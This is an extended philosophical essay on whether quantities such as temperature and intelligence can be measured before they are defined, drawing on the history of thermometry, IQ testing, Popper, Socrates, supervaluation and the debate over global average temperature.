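De Luc's assumption was about heat, and people had only recently begun to separate heat from temperature. His table labels the calculated temperatures "real degree of heat". The Scottish chemist Joseph Black had drawn the distinction around 1760. Ice melting in a warm room takes in heat for hours, yet a thermometer in the slush stays at the freezing point until the ice has gone. If temperature were the quantity of heat in a body, the reading would rise. Black called the heat that goes into melting "latent". He also recognised that different substances need different quantities of heat for the same rise in temperature.

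Probably no one could have discovered this by analysing the word "heat". Black needed a thermometer to notice that the temperature stays constant, and an imperfect one was good enough. But the episode only partly supports measuring first and defining later. For well over a century, experimenters had used a good instrument without a clear account of what it measured. Anyone who had asked them "but what is heat?" would have been pointing to a real confusion, although the confusion did not make the readings worthless.

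Black's distinction did not settle whether De Luc had calculated correctly. Many theorists around 1800 thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, but they disagreed about how bodies hold it. John Dalton argued in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed, and that the smaller volume can hold less caloric. He concluded that the temperature should rise, as the water level does in a bucket that is made narrower, and so De Luc's mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy had concluded in 1803 that they were colder, because he thought that some caloric combines with matter and does not affect a thermometer.

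Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric in 1821 to argue that gas thermometers are accurate. He let ρ stand for the density of a gas and c for the free caloric in each of its molecules, and derived two formulas:

P = K₁ρ²c² (pressure)

T = K₂ρc² (temperature)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives P = KρT, where K = K₁/K₂. In a sealed vessel of fixed size, ρ does not change, so the pressure is exactly proportional to the temperature. This is very nearly true of air, even though the derivation relies on caloric, which does not exist. Laplace defined temperature as the density of free caloric in space, and a scientist who had refused to measure anything until there was a theoretical definition might well have ended up with that one.

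### Regnault's test

The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried to measure temperature without relying on theories of heat. In results published in 1847, he used a requirement called comparability. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must give the same reading in the same circumstances, and all thermometers of its type must agree with each other. This avoids circularity, because nobody has to know the true temperature to see that two instruments differ. The requirement assumes only that a body has no more than one temperature at a time.

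Mercury thermometers failed the test because glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass read 354 and mercury in crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5. Air thermometers, which show the temperature by the pressure of enclosed air, did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and they agreed to within about 0.3 degrees up to 340. Not every gas was suitable, since a thermometer filled with sulphuric acid gas differed from an air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees at 320.

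Regnault's air thermometers contained mercury thermometers, which he used to find the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. He was relying on the type of instrument he had just discredited. Chang thinks this was legitimate, because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result, and because mercury and air agreed well at moderate temperatures. Regnault was testing whether the final readings agreed.

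His test might not have given an answer, because several types of thermometer could have passed and still disagreed with one another, or every type could have failed. Instruments can also agree on a wrong figure. Mercury thermometers cannot measure the temperature at which mercury freezes, so in 1837 Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which registers temperature through an electric current in two joined metals. It gave −40.5 degrees, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Chang, quoted by NYU, describes Pouillet's air, electrical and alcohol readings as a "consistent ring of measurement methods". The modern figure is about −38.8. The agreement was good evidence that the methods were measuring the same thing, but it could not show that they did not share an error.

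### Kelvin's scale and epistemic iteration

Regnault's scale still depended on the behaviour of air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted one that depended on no particular material, and in 1848 he proposed to base it on the theory of heat engines. In the version he adopted in the 1850s, an ideal engine takes a quantity of heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives up Q₂ to a cold one. The temperatures of the two bodies are then in the same ratio as the quantities of heat:

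T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

The ratio is the same whatever substance drives the engine. Physicists now had a definition of temperature that did not refer to a thermometer, about 250 years after the first thermoscopes.

Nobody can build an ideal engine, so the definition provided no way to measure temperature. Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a porous plug and used ordinary thermometers to measure the slight change in temperature. From this they could calculate how far each gas departs from an ideal gas, whose readings would match the absolute scale exactly. These corrections were small, so small errors in the thermometers mattered little. As Mapping Ignorance notes, physicists now treat gas thermometers as better approximations to absolute temperature because of this connection with the ideal gas.

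Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists adopt a standard that they cannot fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Mathematicians can calculate square roots in a similar way, by repeated guesses. To find the square root of 2, they can start with 1 and average it with 2 divided by 1, which gives 1.5. Averaging 1.5 with 2 divided by 1.5 gives about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. They can check each guess by squaring it. Physicists had no such check on temperature, and judged each new standard by whether it was more consistent, covered a wider range and fitted better with the rest of what they knew.

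Economics from the Top Down's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020) argues that precise measurement follows from precise definition. It says that Newton defined mass as force divided by acceleration, and that psychologists have no comparable definition of intelligence. Mass is a doubtful example, because merchants had weighed goods on balances for thousands of years before Newton, and the *Principia* actually defines mass as a quantity of matter, found from density and volume. Measuring acceleration also requires a clock, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bridgman's observation that the use of clocks is circular, since physicists use them to establish the basic laws but trust a clock because of the laws that govern its mechanism.

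The blog is right that a definition helps us see where an instrument goes wrong. For example, a bathroom scale gives the wrong mass in an accelerating lift, and the definition of mass explains why.

### Cars, numbers and aeroplanes

Muehlhauser argued for discussing AGI before defining it, and one of his examples was self-driving cars. Engineers made steady progress on them with no agreed definition of one. But MIRI adds in a note that they had many exact measures, such as accident rates, speed, and how often a car got stuck. In 2005 several robotic cars finished a 132-mile off-road course, a result that was easy to verify. The engineers were measuring things that already had clear definitions, and they left only the general term vague. Their progress is a good reason not to delay research for lack of a definition, but it is not an example of measuring something undefined. The vagueness also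 mattered more once cars were nearly ready for the road and people had to decide who was responsible for the driving. In 2014 the engineering body SAE International published a scale of six levels of automation.

Muehlhauser also quoted the physicist Milan Ćirković, who pointed out that mathematicians properly defined "number" only in the twentieth century, after the development of axiomatic set theory. This was no obstacle to counting, because people who count the same sheep get the same answer. The square root of −1, another of Muehlhauser's examples, is more instructive. Mathematicians used it for some two hundred years without knowing what it meant, because it shortened their work and led to correct results. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli considered the equation x³ = 15x + 4, for which the standard formula gives

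x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

No ordinary number has a negative square, but Bombelli calculated with √−1 anyway and found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. They add up to 4, which solves the equation because 64 = 60 + 4. Anyone who thought √−1 was nonsense could still check the answer without using it. People who use "intelligence" without a definition can also offer checks, such as predictions about who will do well at school. A correct prediction shows that a score carries information, though not what the score measures. Muehlhauser accepted that a term carrying no information would be useless.

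The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has argued that people can see AI models are getting better without a precise definition of intelligence. In a talk reported in *What is intelligence?* (Vastola, 2025), he compared AI with early aviation. The Wright brothers went from gliders to flights of tens of feet, then hundreds, and by 1905 many miles, without needing to define flying. People could quibble about whether the machines really flew, since birds stayed up longer and had far better control, but within about ten years aeroplanes were playing a major part in a world war.

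Vastola finds this reasonable, and has little patience with people who dismiss each new achievement because nobody has defined intelligence. But he thinks a rough definition still helps people work out what they are looking for and separate practical questions from philosophical ones. "Our definition doesn't have to be perfectly precise—just useful," he writes. He borrows an analogy from the physicist Max Tegmark. Suppose someone proposed an "athletic quotient" that ranked every Olympic athlete on one scale. A person strong enough to lift 500 kilograms is probably too bulky to win at gymnastics, so the ranking would depend on how much each sport counted. Similarly, a new model that does better than the old one at almost everything is more capable on almost any definition, but if it is better at mathematics and worse at planning, whether it is more capable depends on the definition.

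### Is intelligence like electricity?

The American educational psychologist Arthur Jensen remarked in a famous 1969 article that intelligence, like electricity, is easier to measure than to define. Jensen (1978) later summarised the article in *How much can we boost IQ and scholastic achievement?*, writing that individual differences in intelligence "can be reliably measured". Like Boring, he cited the similar rankings that different tests produce, in an article published by Caltech.

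People measured electrical effects long before they knew about electrons. Early experimenters compared charges by how far apart two strips of gold leaf sprang. Physicists now measure charge, current and voltage as separate quantities, rather than measuring "electricity". A spark from a doorknob can involve thousands of volts but very little charge, so nobody can say how much electricity it has without first saying which quantity they mean. If the comparison holds, intelligence may also turn out to be several things. *Intelligence across humans and machines* reports an observation by the intelligence researcher James Flynn that Jensen himself later gave up the word "intelligence" because he thought it lacked precision and consensus. He wrote instead about mental abilities and g.

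Hans Eysenck, a London psychologist and one of the best-known defenders of IQ, took the comparison with physics further in *The Structure and Measurement of Intelligence* (1979). He wrote that the concept of temperature began with everyday experience of fire and ice, just as the concept of intelligence began with the observation that some people learn difficult things easily and others struggle. His best example is gravity, because it shows that predictions can stay accurate even when scientists completely change their account of what they are predicting. Newton treated gravity as a force and Einstein treated it as a warping of space-time, yet Newton's equations still describe falling apples as well as ever.

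Eysenck also held that it is meaningless to ask whether an IQ test really measures intelligence, because intelligence is a concept, not a thing to compare the test with. The history of temperature counts against him. De Luc and Regnault spent years asking whether thermometers really measured temperature, and they made progress. Eysenck called the choice of mercury "more or less accidental", since thousands of substances expand with heat, though he added that some are more useful than others. That understates the differences between them. Water would have been a very bad choice, and Regnault could demonstrate why air was better than mercury at high temperatures.

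*Differential Psychology Quote du Jour*, a page of quotations, attributes to Eysenck a 1981 remark that heat, very much like intelligence, is ultimately "defined in terms of the measuring instruments used". But Thomson's scale had ended the dependence of temperature on the measuring instrument more than a century earlier.

Eysenck's earlier chapter, *What Do Intelligence Tests Really Measure?*, has a better defence against the charge that psychologists cannot agree on a definition. It notes that a politician might define petrol as a cause of trouble in the Middle East, a garage owner as what makes cars go, and a housewife as a stain remover. All three are talking about the same substance, so differing definitions do not prove that people mean different things. Unlike a can of petrol, however, intelligence cannot be put in front of people to confirm that they mean the same thing.

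### What could overrule an intelligence test?

The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin answered the comparison with thermometers in 1974. They argued that people had good reason to trust thermometers, because there was a theory of what they measured and different instruments agreed. The early thermoscope responded to both temperature and pressure, and physicists had to learn to tell the two apart. Block and Dworkin also accused the testers of wanting to "have their cake and eat it too". Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, takes this to mean that psychologists avoided explaining intelligence by defining it by the tests, yet still interpreted the scores as measures of something real in the mind.

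The philosopher Gökhan Akbay has developed this criticism by comparing the two histories in detail, which begin similarly. Binet adjusted his test where it conflicted with outside judgments such as teachers' assessments, and Henry Goddard, who brought it to America, came to believe in it when the results matched his staff's opinions of the children at his institution. David Wechsler, who designed the main rival to Terman's test, complained that it made no sense to use school progress as evidence that the test worked if Binet had built it to avoid relying on teachers. One answer, suggested by the thermoscope, is that people can trust a rough judgment enough to choose an instrument and then use the instrument to correct the judgment.

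Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill faced the same circular problem as the makers of mercury thermometers. In 1937 they wanted a scale on which each point stood for an equal amount of intelligence. The only statistical method available required them to assume that intelligence follows a normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape with most people near the middle. They admitted that this assumption might be false and that they could check it only if they already had a scale with equal units, which they called "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". The psychologist Quinn McNemar observed in 1942 that a test maker could produce many different distributions of scores by changing the difficulty of the questions. So the bell curve of IQ scores is not evidence that intelligence itself has that shape.

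An IQ score therefore resembles a thermoscope reading more than a temperature. The rankings can be very useful, but equal gaps between scores need not represent equal differences in intelligence. Flynn suggests a partial remedy in *Measuring Two Different Things* (Cato Unbound, 2007). If relative scores are linked strongly enough to what people can do in practice, researchers can translate them into rough absolute judgments of competence. They might, for instance, find the score above which most people can follow complicated written instructions.

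Physicists escaped their circle with the help of instruments that worked on different principles. Akbay does not think school grades can do this for intelligence, because exams are too similar to intelligence tests. Eysenck saw the need for something more independent. In a sympathetic account, *Hans Eysenck's theory of intelligence, and what it reveals about him*, Gottfredson (2016) says that Eysenck wanted to turn the field from testing technology back to the question of what intelligence is. His laboratory studied reaction times and evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to stimuli such as sounds. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Eysenck claimed that evoked potentials correlated with Wechsler's test as highly as Binet's test did.

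The biologist Stephen Jay Gould replied that even if this were so, it would not show that intelligence is inborn. Eysenck fairly objected that he had not been arguing about that. Scalp electrodes and a booklet of puzzles have so little in common that strong agreement between them would need an explanation, as did the agreement between Pouillet's thermocouple and alcohol readings. But later attempts to reproduce such high correlations had mixed results.

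Akbay's deeper objection is that if researchers value a brain measure only because it matches IQ, it cannot provide an independent check on IQ. This rule is too strict for a field that is just beginning to measure something, since physicists also trusted new thermometers partly because they matched old ones. The difficulty comes when the measures disagree. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier reported that people with higher test scores showed less brain activity while solving reasoning puzzles, which suggested that their brains were more efficient. A later study found that high scorers showed more activity in the relevant networks on harder tasks. No theory yet lets researchers use such readings to decide that a particular IQ score is too high or too low.

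Akbay accepts that the early testers did not need an agreed definition, but objects that new tests have mostly had to agree with old ones. Terman and Merrill, for example, judged their 1937 revision partly by how well it matched the original. Testers did make real corrections, though. On the Stanford-Binet, a child who stayed the same number of standard deviations below average would score about 76 at age six and 84 at fourteen. Wechsler removed this distortion by scoring people on how many standard deviations they were from the average for their age. This made rankings easier to compare across ages, but did not require him to know more about what intelligence is.

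## Can the demand for a definition be pressed against any claim?

If a psychologist defines intelligence as "the ability to learn and reason", an objector can ask what reasoning is and what counts as learning, then question each further answer in the same way. The objector could do the same with claims about poverty, disease or the weather. Since every claim fails this standard, failing it doesn't show that claims about intelligence are worse than others.

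### The regress

In 1937 the British politician Richard Crossman suggested that if the law made politicians define any term they used, their speeches would be shorter and many of their disagreements would turn out to be verbal. The philosopher Karl Popper replied in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that the speeches would be infinitely long. A definition explains one term by using others, which may be just as vague, and Crossman's law would require the politician to define those too. Popper compared this with proof, which moves the question of truth from the conclusion back to the premises. Defining every term is impossible for the same reason that proving every statement is. *Ayn Rand & Epistemology 24* (2012), a post on the blog Ayn Rand Contra Human Nature that criticizes the novelist's faith in definitions, reproduces Popper's argument.

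In his lecture notes *Definition*, Diller (2011) starts with "The cat sat on the mat" and replaces "cat" with "carnivore of genus *Felis*", then "carnivore" with "flesh-eating animal", then "animal" with a phrase about organised beings that have life, sensation and voluntary motion. A few steps later he has to explain *Felis*, which is "the cat genus", and "cat" is back in the sentence. Any dictionary has a limited number of words, so every chain of definitions must either return to an earlier word or stop at an undefined one.

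Popper considered the reply that people who ask for definitions only want them for troublesome words, such as "democracy" and "liberty". He thought that defining even those words could only make matters worse. A clever politician could define democracy as "the rule of the general will", and nobody would dare to criticize him because he had met the highest standard of precision.

Popper is right that a bad definition can protect a bad claim, but he goes too far, because a good definition can make a claim easier to check. Suppose the politician says instead that a country is a democracy if its voters can remove the government at regular elections. A listener can then ask whether the last government to lose an election left office. The regress makes it impossible to define every term, but people can still define some, just as they can prove some things without proving everything. They can stop,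 as Stevens advised, once they reach words that they all apply in the same way.

Popper also thought that scientists use definitions only to abbreviate longer phrases, so they could leave them all out and lose nothing except brevity. His example, in the abridged chapter *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (Sabhlok City, 2006), is "A puppy is a young dog." Aristotle would have read this as a description of what a puppy essentially is. Diller explains that one can also read it from right to left, as a decision to use the short word "puppy" in place of "young dog".

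Popper argued that science can be precise even though its words are vague, because scientists phrase their statements so that the vagueness does not matter. "Sand-dune" is vague, since nobody can say how many inches high a heap of sand must be to count as one. A geologist can still use the word for many purposes, and when height matters she can write "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". Popper thought that even Einstein's work on simultaneity had corrected a false assumption about the world rather than an imprecise word.

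In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper says that "one should never try to be more precise than the problem situation demands". More precision helps when, for example, two theories make predictions so close together that only a finer measurement could tell them apart. This rule can justify asking for a definition as well as refusing to give one. Suppose one researcher says that schooling raises intelligence and another denies it, but the first counts vocabulary as part of intelligence and the second counts only the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. They may agree about all the test results, and they cannot find out whether they disagree about anything besides the meaning of the word until they say what they mean by it.

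Diller calls "what is" questions lazy because people often ask them before working out what they want to know. He recommends replacing "What is consciousness?" with Popper's question of which biological achievements consciousness helps with. Similarly, someone who asks "What is intelligence?" might want to know whether a test predicts which recruits will learn to repair radios, and a psychologist could answer that.

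### Socrates and Euthyphro

Plato's Socrates seems to have had a more ambitious reason for asking. In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a labourer and is certain that this is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, he answers that it is what he is doing now. That is only an example, and Socrates wants to know the one feature that makes all pious acts pious, so that he can use it as a standard for judging any act. In the *Meno*, Socrates says that he cannot know whether virtue can be taught because he does not know what virtue is, just as someone who had no idea who Meno was could not know whether Meno was handsome or rich.

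The principle behind such passages, which scholars call the priority of definition, is that one cannot know anything about a thing until one can define it. If it is true, "but what is intelligence?" is a good objection to every claim about intelligence, unless the speaker can define it.

The British philosopher Peter Geach rejected the principle in a 1966 commentary on the *Euthyphro* and called it the Socratic fallacy. He found two assumptions in it. The first is that a person who knows that a word applies to something must be able to give a general criterion for applying it. Geach answered that people know many things without being able to define the words they use to express them. A child knows that a coin is money long before she can say what money is. The second assumption is that examples don't help in finding out what a word means. Geach thought this one did real harm, because two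 people who disagree about a definition and are not allowed to use examples have little left to argue from.

Socrates himself depends on examples when he refutes people. In the *Republic*, he tests the suggestion that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has borrowed by asking about a man who borrows weapons from a friend who later goes mad and wants them back. Everyone agrees that returning them would not be just, so they drop the definition, although none of them can yet say what justice is. Diller gives a more recent example from *Star Trek*. A character defines living things as those that can consume food, derive energy from it, grow, adapt to their surroundings and reproduce, and the android Data points out that a candle flame fits the description. This is a good objection only because people are more confident that a flame is not alive than they are of any definition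 of life.

Defenders of Socrates have answered Geach in several ways. The Plato scholar Gregory Vlastos argued that the principle is absent from the earliest dialogues, which he thought closest to the historical Socrates. In the *Apology*, Socrates says he knows that it is wrong to disobey one's superior, and he offers no definition. Others accept that Socrates held such a principle but think it concerned only knowledge in a strict sense, so that people without a definition can still hold true beliefs about virtue and reason from them. Another reply is that Socrates puts his question to people who claim to be experts. Euthyphro boasts of exact knowledge of divine matters and is relying on it in a case that most people, including his family, think he has got wrong. On this reading, Socrates wants a definition to settle disputed cases and does not deny that people can recognise clear ones without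 it.

The passage in the *Meno* is hard to reconcile with some of these replies, and scholars still disagree about it. But the last reply describes a reasonable demand, whether or not Socrates made it. If a psychologist says that a child with a borderline score lacks the intelligence for an ordinary school, the parents are entitled to ask what she means by intelligence. They have much less reason to ask for a definition when a teacher remarks that one pupil is quicker than another.

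### "Stand roughly there"

Ludwig Wittgenstein had a simpler reply to people who think that a word without exact boundaries is useless. In the *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines telling someone to stand roughly there. The instruction sets no exact boundary, but the person goes and stands in a suitable spot. He also asks whether we are being inexact when we don't give the distance to the Sun to the nearest foot, or the width of a table to a carpenter to the nearest thousandth of an inch. He thought that people call something "inexact" to criticize it for falling short of what they need, and that what they need varies.

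In a *Blue Book* passage that Diller quotes, Wittgenstein adds that there may be no true definition to find. He says that assuming there must be one would be like supposing that whenever children play with a ball, they follow strict rules.

An inexact instruction can fail. A film director who needs an actor in focus puts tape on the floor, because people told to stand "roughly there" may end up a metre apart. So the defence of an inexact word depends partly on whether people apply it in much the same way, which an objector can test. If ten teachers rank the same pupils by intelligence and produce ten unrelated lists, they need a more exact standard.

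### Machines larger than people

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* on April Fools' Day as a parody of arguments against the possibility of superhuman AI. They gave seven proofs that no machine could be larger than a human. One is that humans have no maximum size, because they can stand on chairs or climb on each other's shoulders. Another is that no machine could be larger than the same machine together with a person. They admit in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but explain that their predictions concern a more general kind of largeness.

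Their second proof is a version of the objection from definitions. In numbered steps, it goes like this:

1. There are endlessly many ways to measure largeness, including height, volume and weight.
2. People who predict machines of more than human size do not have a particular measure in mind.
3. Any future machine will be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others.
4. Therefore no claim that a machine will be larger than a human is true. To use a phrase of the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, such claims are "not even wrong".

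The first two premises are true, or nearly so. But the conclusion follows only if we add an unstated premise, that a claim cannot be true if it contains a word with several readings and the speaker has not chosen between them. By that standard, hardly anything people say would be true. "It rained heavily last night" could refer to the total rainfall or the peak rate, but if the streets flooded after six hours of downpour, the sentence was true.

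The third premise would strengthen the argument more, but ordinary measures of size do not support it. Garfinkel and colleagues suggest the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height as an example of a more complicated measure, but a cargo ship scores higher than a person even on that. The ship would score lower only on something like shortness, which nobody would accept as a measure of largeness.

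A 2024 sequel, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers*, is mostly an essay by the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet arguing that no machine will ever solve the puzzle faster than a human. The essay's prompt describes the original as a satire on arguments that mostly "prove too much" or treat humans as special. An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would establish something absurd. Checking for this is a good way to find out that an argument has a fault, but not where the fault is.

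### True on every reading

Philosophers who study vagueness have a method for evaluating claims that contain vague words, called supervaluation. Kit Fine gave the best-known version in 1975. An admissible reading is a precise meaning that someone could give a vague word without departing from its established use. For "tall", admissible readings might include "over 183 centimetres" and "over 185 centimetres", but not "over 20 centimetres". A claim that uses the word is true if it is true on every admissible reading, and false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it is neither true nor false until somebody chooses a reading.

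Here are rough figures for a person, a large cargo ship and a long fishing rod stood on its end:

| | Person | Cargo ship | Fishing rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.7 m | 60 m | 4 m |
| Volume | 0.07 m³ | 500,000 m³ | 0.0005 m³ |
| Weight | 70 kg | 150,000,000 kg | 0.4 kg |

The ship is larger than the person on all three readings of "larger", so that claim is true and nobody has to define the word first. Any index that combines the three measurements will also rank the ship above the person, as long as it goes up whenever height, volume and weight all go up. The rod is taller than the person but has much less volume and weight. "The rod is larger than the person" is therefore neither true nor false as it stands, and it is fair to ask anyone who asserts it what they mean.

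This also shows where the parody's proof goes wrong. Having many readings isn't a problem for a claim if they all give the same answer. To show that a claim needs a definition, an objector has to produce two admissible readings that give different answers.

Critics of this method point out that it can be vague whether a reading is admissible, so an objector may reopen the argument by proposing a new one. The parody mocks this move in its sixth proof, which says that the truly meaningful kind of largeness is the one people have in mind when they call someone "larger than life". That is a different sense of the word, not another reading of physical size, and introducing it halfway through the argument would be equivocation. Some philosophers also dislike that supervaluation makes "either the rod is larger than the person or it is not" true, although neither half is true by itself. Others think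 that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can know. None of these disputes affects the cargo ship, which is larger than the person on any of the rival theories.

The parody can also mislead people about intelligence because size has agreed units, and anyone with a tape measure and a set of scales can check the figures for the rod. Intelligence has no such units, which was Terman and Merrill's difficulty. The lack of units matters less than it seems to. Supervaluation needs only a ranking on each reading, so it is enough to know that the ship is heavier, without knowing by how much.

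A bigger problem is that people disagree about which readings belong on the list. They accept height, volume and weight as aspects of size, but they dispute whether intelligence includes creativity, social skill or practical judgment, and some would add consciousness. Each addition makes it harder for a claim to be true on every reading. "An adult human is more intelligent than a goldfish" would probably be true on any list that anyone has seriously proposed, but a comparison between a gifted novelist and a gifted engineer would probably fail on most of them. Even when people agree that something belongs on the list, they may disagree about how to test it.

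The parody is also directed at the charge of meaninglessness, the most extreme form of the objection. It does not answer Uther's milder complaint that the term is badly defined or Adams's demand for a formal theory. A speaker asked what "large" means can also give the ship's tonnage instead, but it is less obvious what the corresponding figure would be for a mind.

### Is there a global temperature?

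Some scientists have seriously made the parody's argument about global temperature. In *Does a Global Temperature Exist?*, Essex, McKitrick and Andresen (2006) argued that the Earth has no physically meaningful global temperature and that nobody can therefore say it is warming. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics* in 2007.

"Does a Global Temperature Exist?" starts from the difference between quantities that add up and quantities that do not. Two one-kilogram bags of sugar weigh two kilograms together, but two rooms at 20 degrees do not have a combined temperature of 40 degrees. Since a total of temperatures means nothing, the paper argues, dividing it by the number of thermometers cannot make it meaningful. The paper compares the result to the average of the telephone numbers in a directory. It also points out that a glacier melts because of the temperature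 where it is, not because of an average.

Their second argument is the one that resembles the parody. There are infinitely many kinds of average, and many of them belong to a family with the formula

Mᵣ = [(T₁ʳ + T₂ʳ + … + T_Nʳ) / N]^(1/r)

where T₁ to T_N are the temperatures and r is a number that one is free to choose. If r is 1, this is the ordinary average. The paper gives physical uses for three other values. With r = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which appears in some calculations about radiation. With r = 2 it is related to kinetic energy. With r = 4 it is related to the heat that bodies radiate, which is proportional to the fourth power of their absolute temperature.

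To show that the choice matters, Essex and colleagues imagined a glass of ice water at 2 °C and a cup of coffee at 33 °C in a room at 20 °C. The water warms and the coffee cools until both are at 20, so all the averages must end at 20, but they start at different values. The second column below gives the starting averages calculated in Celsius, and the third gives them calculated in kelvin, the absolute scale, and converted back to Celsius.

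| Average | Start, calculated in Celsius | Start, calculated in kelvin | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = −1 | 3.8 | 16.7 | 20 |
| r = 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| r = 2 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 20 |
| r = 4 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 20 |

In Celsius, two of the averages rise and two fall, so the pair of drinks seems to be warming and cooling at once. In kelvin, all four rise. Only the kelvin figures have a physical meaning, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water, and the square or fourth power of a Celsius temperature does not correspond to anything. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the units. The mathematical point is still correct, because averages calculated in kelvin can also move in opposite directions. If the room were at 18 °C, the average with r = 4 would fall slightly, from 18.7 to 18 °C, while the other three rose.

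They then used real temperature records from 1979 to 2000 from twelve weather stations, in places as different as Phoenix, Dublin and Halley in Antarctica. The ordinary average rose by 0.06 °C per decade. When they repeated the calculation with values of r from −125 to 125, most of the trends were negative. They concluded that the data show neither global warming nor global cooling, because both depend on a choice that physics does not determine.

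Values of r as large as 125 give very strange averages, however. Take one place at 27 °C (300 kelvin) and another at −23 °C (250 kelvin). When r is 125, a change of one degree in the warm place affects the average more than six billion times as much as the same change in the cold place. In effect, the average depends only on the hottest station. For the four values of r with a physical use, neither place ever has as much as twice the influence of the other. The paper also gives a less extreme example from another family of averages, in which cold places counted for about seven times as much as places 50 degrees warmer and the trend was −0.04 °C per decade. That is a fairer challenge, but someone would still have to explain why cold places should count for so much more. A dozen stations are also too few to represent the planet, as the paper more or less accepts when it calls that question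 secondary.

Reactions were sharply divided. A review in a mathematics database, *Does a global temperature exist?* (2007), credited the three with exposing "obvious weaknesses" in attempts to define a global temperature, while Rabett Run's *An open book test* (2007), a climate blog post, accused them of basic mistakes about thermodynamics. The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad answered more fully in RealClimate's *Does a Global Temperature Exist?* (2007), saying that climatologists choose the ordinary average because it suits what they want to find out. Carbon dioxide affects temperatures everywhere, whereas local weather warms some places and cools others. When scientists average many stations, the local differences tend to cancel out and the common change remains. If a hundred stations each vary randomly and independently by about one degree, their average varies by only about a tenth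 of a degree.

Benestad also argued that the paper's objection applies too widely. If the global average temperature is meaningless, it is hard to see why the average for a region or a summer is not. Weather models treat the air over 10 or 20 kilometres as having a single temperature, and their forecasts are useful. He added that one could follow sea level instead of temperature, which would answer the complaint about adding temperatures because volumes of water can be added.

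Essex and colleagues accept something very close to supervaluation. They say that Miami in January, at 20 to 30 °C, is certainly warmer than Toronto, at −15 to −5 °C, because every possible average agrees. The same is true of the Sun and Pluto. They deny that this helps with climate change, because the range of temperatures on Earth, about −80 to 40 °C, is almost the same from one year to the next, so some averages can disagree with others. But a claim is not empty just because some conceivable average disagrees with it. That average must also be an admissible reading of "warmer", and Essex and colleagues admit any average on the grounds that physics does not forbid it.

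One can check whether the present warming depends on the choice of average. Most of the Earth's surface is now warmer than it was in the late nineteenth century. If every place had warmed, every average in the family above would have risen. Some places are exceptions, the best known being a patch of the North Atlantic south of Greenland, but an average would have to give them enormous weight to show cooling. The choice does slightly affect the amount of warming. Suppose that the cold place at 250 kelvin warms by three degrees and the warm place at 300 kelvin by one, roughly as in the Arctic and the tropics. The ordinary average rises by 2.0 degrees, the average with r = 4 by 1.7 and the average with r = −1 by 2.2. Oceanographers have also measured a long rise in the heat stored in the oceans. Since amounts of heat can be added together, that result doesn't depend on averaging temperatures.

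So "the Earth has warmed" is like the claim about the cargo ship, and nobody needs to define global temperature before making it. "The Earth has warmed by more than 1.5 degrees" is more like the claim about the fishing rod, because the answer depends on the definition. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments said they would try to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but they did not specify which years count as pre-industrial or how long the average must stay above the limit. By most estimates, 2024 was more than 1.5 degrees warmer than the late nineteenth century, but climate scientists did not treat the limit as broken because they usually judge it by an average over about twenty years. People who argue about the limit are therefore right to ask for a definition.

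### Rigor for other people

Someone who asks for a definition of intelligence but not of crime or poverty is applying a stricter standard to one claim than to others like it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander named this habit in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). His main example is a cattle thief based on the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who is supposed to have said that nobody can step into the same river twice because everything is always changing. Alexander's Heraclitus tells ranchers in the Old West that the cow he took is no longer the one they owned, but he expects his banker to recognise him as the person who deposited the profits. He could apply his theory to everyone and give up property, or he could live like other people and keep the theory for philosophy. Alexander objects only to his applying it selectively to justify theft.

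In another example, an official called the Science Czar dislikes the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps the economy, he asks for a stricter statistical test. When they meet it, he asks for a randomized trial, and then he worries about unpublished studies. Then a statistically insignificant result from six restaurants in Ohio points the other way, and he declares the question settled.

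Alexander applies this to IQ by comparing it with the crime rate, which combines arson, theft and other offences that may rise and fall for different reasons. Arson may increase when fire insurance pays well, and theft when incomes are more unequal. He doubts that anyone has ever proved that a single general factor underlies them all, yet people discuss the crime rate without embarrassment. If the same people say that nobody may mention IQ until psychologists have a perfect statistical proof of g, he suspects they are "out to steal cows". He exempts the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a well-known critic of g, because Shalizi is equally hard on everything.

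The comparison is a useful check on one's own objections, but two claims may deserve different standards because their content differs. A minister who reports that crime has fallen is usually describing a count of offences, not claiming that a single underlying cause has weakened. Some psychologists do claim that g is a cause, so it is reasonable to ask them for evidence that nobody would ask of the minister. The consequences of two claims can also differ. A hospital needs better evidence to operate on a patient than to offer a glass of water.

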